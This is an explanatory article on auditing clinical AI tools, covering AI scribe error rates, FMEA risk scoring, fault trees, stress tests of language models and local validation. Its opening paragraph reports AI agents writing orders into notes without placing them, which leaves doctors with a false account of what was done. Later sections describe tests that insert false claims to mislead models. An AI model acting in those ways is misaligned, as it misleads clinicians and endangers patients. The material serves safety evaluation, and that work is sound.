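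Agents are language models that can operate other software, for example to order a test or prescribe a drug, so they can also fail by taking wrong actions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in copies of real patient records and checked what they did in the records. When the two best models failed to carry out an action, it was mainly because they wrote the right order in the note but never placed it. A doctor reading that note would think the order had been placed. Errors also carry forward from one step to the next, so *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026) lists misuse of tools and loss of patient information during long tasks as separate failure modes.

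### How often these failures happen

Several groups have published error rates since the start of 2025. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari and colleagues, reports the largest manual check of clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the fabrications they found could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Evaluators for Ontario played two simulated consultations to 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of the advice four models gave to patients.

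| Task | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes and summaries | Asgari and colleagues: clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 set-ups | Invention rate 1.47%, omission rate 3.45% |
| Note-taking, real visits | Taylor and colleagues: 31 doctors rated 356 drafts from their own clinics in 2024 | Omissions in 18% of notes, inventions in 11.5%, a potentially serious error in 5.3% |
| Note-taking, simulated visits | Ontario: 20 products, two conversations (Canadian HR Reporter) | 9 products invented content, 12 recorded the wrong drug, 17 missed mental-health details |
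| Medication histories, simulated | *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*: 2,160 items checked against a human record | 46 items wrong (2%) |
| Advice to doctors | Wu and colleagues: 100 written cases, 24 AI systems | Potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases |
| Advice to patients | Draelos and colleagues: 222 questions, four models (*No-Harm-Jury*) | 5 to 13% of answers unsafe |
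| Acting in patient records | *PhysicianBench*: 100 tasks, 12 models | Best model completed 46% in one attempt, and 28% in all of three attempts |

Asgari and colleagues counted sentences and Taylor and colleagues counted notes, so their rates shouldn't be used to rank the tools. If 1.47% of sentences contained inventions, spread at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Inventions probably cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a rate that sounds negligible per sentence can still affect many patients.

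The designs also have weaknesses. The Davis doctors were volunteers rating notes on their own patients, usually hours after the visit, and could have forgotten the same details that the scribe left out. Two conversations are too few to estimate any single Ontario product's error rate, though the fact that 12 of 20 approved products got a drug wrong at all is worrying. Models also change quickly. The Ontario results apply to products in use up to summer 2025, and the best model in *PhysicianBench* dates from April 2026. A practice that wants to know its own tool's error rate has to measure it.

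Clinicians' own notes have errors too, and few of these studies counted them. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one AI note and one clinician's note from the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67, against 4.83). With so few pairs, the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

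### How a list goes wrong

A list that covers only the model would omit seven of the eight rows in the repeat-prescription table. Teams easily make this mistake if the developer runs the meeting or if they start from published studies, most of which test a model outside the clinic.

A list can also include too few kinds of model failure. Invention gets the most attention, but a team that listed only factual errors would have missed 153 of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues found. *CHI-Bench* (2026) reported a similar pattern in 5,886 failed runs by agents doing healthcare administration and care management. Faulty clinical reasoning accounted for 35.4%, unfinished work for 23.3%, and invention, narrowly defined, for 0.8%.

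The other common gap is that the list includes only failures the team has already seen. Past incidents are worth including, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed. The hidden warning at step 4, for example, would not appear in the practice's incident reports. The history of a manual process also cannot include failures that the software introduces, such as a silent update.

One way around this is to ask the same few questions at every step, whether or not anyone remembers a problem there. What if the information is missing, late, out of date or about the wrong patient? What if it is right and nobody acts on it? At step 2, the missing information could be the scanned kidney test. A result could arrive an hour after the model has drafted its decision, or a father and son with the same name and address could be mixed up. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing how a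 language model works, so the receptionist can answer them as well as the developer.

Even a careful list of failures depends on who wrote it. Liu and colleagues caution that FMEA in hospitals has had problems with both reproducibility and completeness. If the practice has time, it could have two small groups map the same process separately and then merge their lists. The practice could easily have missed any failure that only one group found.

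## Scoring and ranking the failures

Published healthcare analyses list about 63 failure modes on average, and one lists 388, according to *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. A hospital can't work on that many at once, so its team ranks them by risk priority number (RPN).

### How the number works

The team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

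RPN = O × S × D

O is occurrence, S is severity and D is lack of detectability, so a high D means that the failure is hard to detect. The result lies between 1 and 1,000.

Many teams use the scales that Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published in 2016 for radiotherapy, the treatment of cancer with radiation. These are some of the steps:

| Score | O: how often the failure happens | S: effect on the patient | D: share of failures that nobody notices in time |
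|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | None | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.05% | Inconvenience | 0.5% |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | Limited harm | 2% |
| 8 | Under 2% | Potentially serious harm | 15% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophe | Over 20% |

In the first round, the team scores the process as if it had no checks, so that nobody assumes an existing check works. The team then adds checks and scores the process again.

### A worked example: AI reading cancer scans

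*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) illustrates the method by scoring a made-up imaging process, which is simplified and generic. A patient has a PET/CT scan, which shows both the body's structure and how active its tissues are. An AI model marks possible tumours, and doctors interpret the result and choose the treatment. The three researchers, all at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, estimated the scores themselves.

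| Failure | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The model receives an unsuitable scan | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| A doctor misreads the results | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| The model is not robust and gives a wrong output | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Hardware failures are rare and conspicuous, so they rank last. An unsuitable scan should produce an output that looks wrong. A model may overlook a tumour without any visible sign of error, so the researchers scored D at 10. They assumed the worst about the model because a hospital often has no access to the maker's risk analysis.

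Mercolli and colleagues argue that a hospital could still use such a model safely if it strengthened the doctors' check, for instance by allowing more reading time and requiring two people to sign off on each decision. If this lowered D from 10 to 3, the RPN would fall to 3 × 8 × 3 = 72, even though the model would be wrong just as often. The doctor's misreading, at 120, would then become the top priority.

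The occurrence score also looks too low. A 3 means about one case in 2,000, but the Adelaide hip-fracture model was wrong on 2.5% of X-rays, which would score 9 and raise the RPN to 720. The Bern score may cover only a narrow kind of instability, but it is also inconsistent with the rest of the table. In another row, misreadings caused by a faulty AI output have an occurrence score of 6, or 0.2 to 0.5% of cases. These misreadings can't be more common than all their causes combined, and the other causes in the table are too rare to make up the difference. Anyone judging an FMEA can look for mismatches like this without knowing anything about the software.

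### What would justify a lower D

On the task group's scale, a D of 3 means that 0.5% of failures go unnoticed. To justify that score, the doctors would have to catch 199 of every 200 wrong outputs, and a rule that two people must sign is not evidence that they catch that many.

The most direct test is to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers find. Supporting a score as low as 3 takes many planted errors. Even if the reviewers missed none, the hospital would need about 600 to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 0.5%.

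Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, ran a small test of this kind on the Radiation Planning Assistant. This software outlines a patient's organs and plans the radiation treatment, but a person has to type in the dose and the safety margin around the target. The researchers made 20 prostate cancer plans, four of which had a margin of 3 mm instead of the usual 4 to 6 mm. Five physicists reviewed the plans without knowing what the test was about.

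Two of the physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also flagged many correct plans, with specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%. Together, the five missed 8 of 20 chances to catch a wrong margin. That is a 40% miss rate, which corresponds to a D of 10. Putting the words "non-standard margin" in the plan's labels didn't help. The 40% is far above 0.5%, though five reviewers from one institution are too few to establish a precise miss rate.

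The D score also does not reflect false alarms. A reviewer who flags almost every plan will catch almost every error and receive a low D, but colleagues will probably soon start ignoring the flags.

### Fault trees and the value of a second check

FMEA examines failures one at a time, whereas a fault tree starts from a harmful outcome and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Its branches meet at either an "or" gate, where any one of the causes is enough, or an "and" gate, where all of them must happen together.

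In the Bern tree, the AI output can be wrong because the input was faulty or the model failed, so an "or" gate joins these two causes. A wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctors also miss the error, so an "and" gate joins these two events. Each "and" gate represents a safeguard, and Mercolli and colleagues advise having several.

Some invented figures show how the gates work. If the input is faulty for 1% of scans and the model fails on another 2%, the "or" gate adds them, and 3% of outputs are wrong. If a doctor misses 10% of wrong outputs, the "and" gate multiplies 3% by 10%, and 0.3% of patients get a wrong prescription. A second doctor who also misses 10% would seem to cut this to 0.03%.

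That last step holds only if the two doctors' misses are unrelated. The general rule is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses *what the first has missed*

If the model tends to fail on faint tumours, both doctors will find the same cases hard. The second might miss half of what the first missed, which gives 0.15%. If both look only where the software has marked the image, the second doctor adds nothing and the figure stays at 0.3%. The repeat-prescription practice has the same problem when neither its doctor nor its pharmacist has the kidney test.

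Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, found a way to estimate O and D from ordinary records. Physicists at their clinic check each radiotherapy plan before treatment and again during the first week. In 2,358 checks, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more. If both checks catch the same share *c* of the errors that reach them, and there were *N* errors to begin with, then:

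- the first check catches *Nc* = 8
- the second catches (*N* − 8)*c* = 2
- so *c* = 1 − 2/8 = 75%, and *N* = 8/0.75, or about 11

Each check misses 25% of errors, so the two together miss 25% × 25%, or about 6%, which means about one error got past both. The scores for occurrence (O) and detectability (D) are both about 6. A panel of experts from several institutions had put them at 4.4 and 4.7, which implies that these errors happen, and go unnoticed, about a third as often as the clinic's records suggest. The clinic's figure for D is uncertain because it is based on only ten recorded errors, and Kim and colleagues regard the experts' D as compatible with their data.

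This method assumes that the two checks fail independently. If both overlook the same kind of error, the second will find very few, and the formula will overestimate the catch rate. At the same clinic, the first check caught every recorded case of a wrong target dose, so the estimated catch rate was 100%. The records would look the same if both checks had been missing the same errors. Planting errors on purpose could show whether they were.

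### Where the arithmetic misleads

The three scales are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures but the steps between scores are not equal. Going from 1 to 2 on either the occurrence or the detectability scale doubles the RPN, even though it doubles the frequency on the first and makes an unnoticed failure 20 times as likely on the second.

As a result, the RPN can put failures in the wrong order. For example, suppose two failures are equally severe, but the first has O = 5 and D = 5 and the second has O = 10 and D = 2. The first gets the higher RPN because its O × D is 25, compared with 20 for the second. But by the task group's percentages, the first reaches about 4 patients in 100,000 unnoticed (0.2% × 2%), while the second reaches at least 10 (5% × 0.2%).

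Very different failures can also tie, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. A screen that often loads slowly might score 10 × 2 × 6 = 120, the same as the doctor's misreading in the Bern example, which could kill someone. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 72 both for treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan, which had a severity of 9, and for an imaging arm bumping into the treatment couch.

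The occurrence scale has another problem when used for AI. The task group designed it for radiotherapy, where many failures are rare, and everything above 5% scores 10. The AI scribe in the Davis pilot left something out of 18% of notes, so it would score 10, but so would a scribe that did this in 90% of notes. VA staff had the same trouble with severity. A team assessing a language model will probably need an occurrence scale that distinguishes between failure rates above 5%.

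The RPN also doesn't reflect how many patients a failure can affect before anyone notices. Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth score for this. That score would matter for AI because a faulty software update can affect every patient until somebody finds it, while a doctor's slip usually affects one.

Scores also depend on who gives them. The nine physicists in the Rangel study came from different cancer centres in Ontario, and even after discussion they disagreed most about detectability. *Real-time gated proton therapy* reports that medical physicists agreed closely on severity, and that adding radiation therapists to the group widened the disagreement, mainly over detectability and occurrence. Some of this disagreement is useful, because people who do different parts of the job see different failures.

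Sources can even define the same score differently. On the task group's scale, a failure gets a D of 10 if more than 20% of cases go unnoticed. Mercolli and colleagues describe a 10 as a failure that people detect in 20% of cases or fewer. A failure that is caught half the time would score 10 under the first definition but not the second.

For these reasons, Liu and colleagues say the number is useful for ranking risks but does not measure safety, and they warn against setting a threshold for acceptable risk. Many teams set one anyway. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 26 studies with a fixed RPN cut-off for high risk. Ten set it below 100 and six at 150 or higher. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of hospital care for children, lists cut-offs from 65 to 212.5. The doctor's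 misreading in the Bern example, which scored 120, would be high risk under some of these cut-offs but not others.

### Other ways to rank

The simplest change is to drop a score that would be the same for nearly every failure, since multiplying every row by the same number doesn't change the order. The Adelaide hip-fracture audit left out D, the detection score, because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. The auditors scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4, with a 4 for occurrence meaning several times a day and a 1 meaning at most once in six months. The drawback is that the team then has no score that improves when it adds a check.

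The VA's healthcare version of FMEA also multiplies only severity and probability, each rated from 1 to 4, and then uses a decision tree. A failure stays on the list if it scores at least 8 or if it could make the whole process fail by itself. The team then asks whether an effective control already exists, and whether the failure is so obvious that staff would certainly notice it. If either answer is yes, the team can stop analyzing that failure. The team still considers detectability, but has to justify its judgment in words instead of using it to lower the score.

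Car makers replaced the RPN in 2019 with "action priority", a look-up table that sorts failures into high, medium and low priority. It gives most weight to severity and least to detectability. Rangel and colleagues compared it with the traditional radiotherapy rule, which selects the top quarter of failures by RPN plus any with a severity of 8 or more. They used 63 failures scored by nine physicists and combined the scores in three ways.

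| How the scores were combined | Selected by action priority | Selected by the traditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 8 | 24 |
| Highest O, S and D that anyone gave | 38 | 30 |
| Lowest O, highest S, average D | 7 | 30 |

The researchers prefer action priority. It took less than half the time, and adding failures to the list doesn't change the category of the existing ones, as it can when a team selects the top quarter. They also found it less sensitive to disagreement between scorers, but in their table the number of failures it selected varied more, from 7 to 38, compared with 24 to 30 for the traditional rule. Action priority also put a collision between the machine and a patient in the lowest category, despite a severity of 9. A team that wants to put severity first should review every failure with very high severity, whatever its category.

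Ranges show disagreement more accurately. If each score for the Bern model could be one point too high or too low, its RPN lies between 126 and 360. The RPN for the doctor's misreading lies between 54 and 200. The ranges overlap, so the team can't be sure which failure is worse and should probably work on both. In *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process‐based risk priority number for risk assessments*, Chang, Jang and colleagues describe a more elaborate version of the RPN that allows for vague judgements and weights the three factors differently. It deals with ties and equal weighting, but the scores still come from the same experts.

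### Scores for AI tools already in use

In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) in Würzburg, Germany, checked their scores against experience with a radiotherapy machine that uses AI to redraw the patient's organs and adapt the treatment plan at each session. They had listed 122 failure modes before first use. Over the next year, staff delivered 400 adapted sessions and recorded 126 irregularities on the machine, most of which they caught in routine checks. About half of the irregularities concerned ordinary treatments.

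The ranking changed a good deal. The top failure, up from seventh, was that the doctor adapting the plan didn't know the patient's details (RPN 102.4). Failure to enter a delivered session by hand in the hospital's records, which could lead to the wrong total dose, ranked second at 95.2. This failure was new and came from a step the team had added to the workflow after the first analysis. Incorrect target outlines from the software ranked only 19th, at 43.2, although staff had recorded 24 cases in which the suggested target was not good enough.

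No one had anticipated some of the failures. In one case, a target barely fitted within the machine's treatment field, and it no longer fitted when the patient shifted slightly. The second analysis took about 100 hours of staff time, plus about another 100 hours of preparation.

Work on the Radiation Planning Assistant also points to the steps around the model. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* cites an analysis by Nealon and colleagues that found 290 failure modes, with the largest group in editing, reviewing and uploading the outlines. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, physicists and software developers asked language models to suggest failures that earlier analyses of the same tool had missed. This could help because people list only the failures they can imagine, but somebody still has to judge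 which suggestions are real.

For language models used in medicine, *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* scores harms from 0 to 10, weighting frequency and severity equally, and describes the scores as ordinal. Misinformation scores 8 for patients and 7 for clinicians, while diagnostic error and overreliance score 7 and 8. Reported hallucination rates range from about 1% in tightly limited note-taking to over 60% on open-ended cases, and the scores are based on the higher-risk setting. A hospital that uses a model only for notes should therefore not adopt the misinformation score of 8.

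Scoring can also lead a team to choose weak remedies. Halving D lowers the RPN as much as halving O, and adding a check is usually easier than redesigning a process. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 62 radiotherapy studies and found that 54% recommended more checks and 44% more training. None discussed removing a check that addressed a low-ranked failure, so the work kept growing. After their margin test, Court and colleagues put prevention first. They are changing the software to fill in each hospital's usual margin and to warn anyone who alters it.

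### What other methods catch

FMEA asks how each step can fail. Patients can also come to harm when every step works as intended.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s, is a method for finding unsafe interactions. The team starts from the harm to avoid and asks whether it would be unsafe to omit each instruction in the system, to give it in the wrong situation, or to give it too early or too late. In the repeat-prescription practice, one instruction is "issue". Suppose the software reads the record correctly and the model drafts a sensible decision, then a bad kidney result arrives at eleven and the doctor approves the draft at noon. No part has failed, but STPA would lead the team to ask how the doctor learns that the record has changed since the draft.

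Hindmarsh and colleagues list a study that applied both methods to radiosurgery. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe actions and 472 scenarios that could lead to them. These counts measure different things, so they don't prove that STPA found more danger. STPA also has no built-in ranking, so a small practice with 472 scenarios would still have to decide where to start.

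The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) examines everyday variation in how people work. On a quiet day, the practice's receptionist phones a patient about an unclear request. On a busy Monday, the receptionist passes it on and expects the doctor to ask, while the doctor assumes the receptionist already has. Each habit is reasonable on its own, but the combination causes harm because nobody asks the patient. To find such cases, the team has to watch and interview staff, because the official process map won't show them.

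ISO 14971, the international risk standard for makers of medical devices, covers hazards in normal use as well as faults. For example, software that reads scans accurately might find tiny tumours that would never have caused trouble, and lead to needless surgery. An FMEA could leave this out because the software worked as intended. The standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, with no separate score for detectability, so a check lowers the risk only if it makes harm less likely. The standard also requires the maker to evaluate the remaining risk and to keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

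A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It can expose assumptions that an FMEA table reduces to a single digit. For the Bern example with D at 3, a hospital would have to state that doctors catch 199 of every 200 wrong outputs and attach supporting test results.

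## Testing for failures before the tool is used on patients

A claim about how often a tool fails needs test results to support it. Liu and colleagues call testing the most important part of an audit, apart from acting on what the audit finds. The hospital needs cases whose right answers it already knows and that the developer did not use to train the model, because a model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly in a clinic. The tool's version and operating point must also stay fixed, or the results will apply to a different tool.

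### Reading the errors

Exploratory error analysis starts with every case the tool got wrong. The auditor separates the misses from the false alarms and reads each group, looking for recurring features and for mistakes no competent person would make. Correct cases are useful for comparison, since a feature found in half of the misses means little if half of the correct cases have it too. When a feature suggests a pattern, the auditor labels it across the whole test set and calculates the error rate with and without it.

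The typical finding is a group of patients that nobody had thought to list, such as the people with abnormal bones in the Adelaide hip-fracture audit. Plotting the data can also expose a risk before any error occurs. Liu and colleagues show brain scans from four sites, and the raw images differed most from one site to another. If one site had supplied most of the sick patients, a model could have learned to recognise the site instead of the disease.

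This method works only if the errors were recorded. If the reference answers come from doctors who overlooked the disease, the tool's misses will count as correct. The auditor also can't find a failure mode that affects no case in the test set. People see patterns in chance clusters, so the auditor needs new cases to confirm a pattern.

### Comparing subgroups

In subgroup testing, the auditor chooses most of the groups before seeing the results. Some groups are defined by the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or other illnesses. Others are defined by the type of disease, such as faint or obvious tumours, or by how the data was produced, such as the make of scanner. Hospitals rarely label their data for this second set, so the auditor can use the FMEA ranking to help decide which labels are worth the work. Liu and colleagues give the example of skin disease, where steroid creams treat many non-infectious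 rashes but often make infections worse. A tool that confuses the two therefore needs a separate check on those cases.

The auditor then calculates sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals. This typically reveals a gap not visible in the overall figure, like the one between collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain.

If a tool works equally well in 20 groups and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Chance can also hide a real gap. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool underrated the urgency of 17.0% of cases when the patient was Black and 14.3% when the patient was white. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were consistent with anything from a rate 8 percentage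 points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher, so the result can't show that the tool treats both groups equally. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as leads to confirm in a larger sample.

### Changing the input on purpose

In adversarial testing, or stress testing, testers change one detail of a case. The tool's answer should change if the difference is medically relevant and stay the same if it is not. Liu and colleagues cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on a model that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The letter marking the left or right side of the image could mislead the model, as could the position of the patient's shoulders.

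In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to questions that came with medical images. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, although guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o got 3.4% right without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is safer but gives the worst score. For another 40 questions, the team swapped in an image that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to read.

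A stress test shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will happen, which depends on how common the triggering condition is in the clinic. The test also covers only the changes that testers thought to make.

### Stress tests of language models

Free text can vary in far more ways than an X-ray. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models by changing the wording of a case, removing information or adding something false.

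In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient's language became more colourful, accuracy dropped by 10 points for GPT-4o and by 16 for another model, Qwen2.5.

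A rewrite might have changed the medical content by accident, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The choice of cases partly explains the physicians' steadiness, but the models' losses are still a concern. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had reported the same sensitivity to gender and style a year earlier. All five models are now old, so a hospital should use the study's method but not rely on its rates.

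*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested models on 50 health conversations after deleting the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would ask for more information or state what was uncertain. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the share of confident answers ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's own rate was 14% when it judged itself and 30% when the three other models judged it. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges accepted 66 to 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. The study is small, and 14 of the 33 shortened conversations in that sample were still answerable. Even so, a hospital that uses one model to grade another should have clinicians check a sample of the grades.

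When information is missing, models often assume a plausible value and reach a firm conclusion from it. This was the most common error in *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), making up 81.6% of those the researchers classified. Models can also be too hesitant. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 invented patients, each described at four levels of completeness, and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand over to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when given all the evidence, Qwen asked for more half of the time, which in a clinic would send staff looking for information that doesn't exist. Gemini did so 6% of the time and GPT 2%.

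False information did the most damage. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) took 10,932 medical questions and added to each one a false sentence supporting a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. False claims attributed to a guideline or a discharge note were the most persuasive, and overturned 69.5% of answers that had been right. Also adding a true sentence supporting the right answer brought accuracy back to 70.5%, but 18.7% of the originally right answers still changed. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions agreed that the official answer still held after the addition for only 84.3% of them.

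A detail can mislead the tool even if it is true. In borderline cases in the ChatGPT Health study, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the message included a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, though nearly all stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. A worse failure involved a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

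The format of a test can cause a model to fail. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models the same asthma emergency 25 times with a lettered list of answers and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option from the list, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A hospital should therefore test a model in the format its staff or patients will use.

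A model that gives stable answers may still be performing badly. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on 240 cases. All did well on clean text. Under more realistic narratives, some compressed models rarely changed their answers, but only because they had stopped working properly. Extra training on medical text made models less stable, so models labelled "medical" should be tested too.

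The general practice that wants a model to draft repeat-prescription decisions could run a small version of these tests in a few days. It could take 50 old requests with known answers and make three altered copies of each: one without the latest kidney test, one rewritten in an angry patient's words, and one with a false note that the hospital no longer requires blood tests. It should run every copy several times, since the model's answers may vary.

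### Testing on local patients: the Epic sepsis model

A tool can pass its developer's tests and still fail at a particular hospital. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic, an electronic records company, supplied the model to its customers, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals tested the model on 38,455 of their own hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63 (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). At the alert threshold they studied, sensitivity was 33%, and the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. For every 1,000 stays, it flagged about 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis, and missed another 44 who had it. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with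 sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital that reads a vendor's AUC therefore needs to know how the vendor defined the disease and when it counted the disease as starting.

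The timing of the data mattered even more. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and its accuracy was no better than a coin toss. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. Such predictions can look accurate on old records without giving doctors any new information.

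TechTarget reported that Epic had since released version 2.0 of the model in response to the criticism, but that nobody had yet verified whether the new definition of sepsis would make the alerts timely. It also reported that researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and found modest performance.

Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, notes that draft FDA guidance recommends validation at three or more US sites in different regions, with 95% confidence intervals. Testing at several sites would help, but it can't replace a local test. When Wong and colleagues tested a new sepsis prediction model at four US health systems, its performance varied widely between them, and it still produced many alerts, few of which were correct.

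### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on data from current patients, but the staff treating them work as usual and don't see its output. The system stores each output with the time, and reviewers compare the outputs with what happened.

Suppose the repeat-prescription practice does this for four weeks and 1,200 requests. The model's draft differs from the doctor's decision on 90 of them. A pharmacist reviews these 90 without knowing which decision came from the model, and prefers the doctor's in 60, the model's in 20 and neither in 10. In 25 of the 60, the latest blood test was in a scanned letter that the software couldn't read. The pharmacist also checks 100 of the 1,110 requests where the model and the doctor agreed, because both could be wrong.

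Testing on old records would probably have missed the scanned letters, since someone usually tidies a test set before using it. A silent trial uses data as it arrives, with late results, missing fields and the clinic's real mix of patients. It also shows how many alerts staff would get on a normal day and whether warnings come early enough to be useful.

The practice has to decide beforehand what to do if a reviewer finds a danger to a patient. If the model has flagged an allergy that the doctor missed, staying silent to protect the trial would be indefensible. Someone with the authority to step in should therefore review the most serious disagreements between the model and the doctor the same day.

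A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the tool. The doctor might approve the model's wrong drafts, ignore its good ones or stop reading the record. Even a good response may not help if something else is causing the delay. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, point out that hospitals already have systems that identify many deteriorating patients, but staff don't always step up treatment in response. A more accurate alarm would not fix that. They describe a similar problem with software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It can be accurate on recorded calls, but it has not clearly improved how well ambulance services recognise cardiac arrests. To learn how staff will respond, a hospital has to let a few of them use the tool under close supervision.

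### How many clean cases are enough

A tool can have a failure rate above zero and still show no failures in a test. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, this limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

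| Cases with no failure | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 cases. Even if the pharmacist's 100 agreed requests were all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 33 wrong decisions among the 1,110.

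Only relevant cases count towards *n*. If a test includes 1,000 people and 30 of them have the disease, a tool that misses none of the 30 could still miss up to about 10% of patients with that disease. The number is smaller still for subgroups. In a test of 300 cases without a failure, a group that makes up 5% of patients contributes 15, and its failure rate could be as high as 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 cases from the group without a failure, or about 6,000 patients picked at random. Searching the records for members of the group usually takes less work.

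The cases must also be independent and resemble future ones. Sixteen versions of one invented patient do not count as 16 patients, and ten runs on the same record do not count as ten. The rule also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any failure.

Random testing is too slow for the worst errors. At 1,200 requests a month, the practice would need more than two years without a methotrexate error to show that the model gives daily instead of weekly doses in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. Testing methotrexate requests specifically is faster. If the model handles 300 varied ones correctly, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. If one request in 500 is for methotrexate, the error would then occur in fewer than 1 in 50,000 requests overall, provided the test requests resemble real ones. Even so, the practice should add a fixed rule to its prescribing software that blocks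 daily methotrexate whatever the model drafts.

### Go, go with limits, or stop

The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees the test results, because a failure is easy to excuse after months of work.

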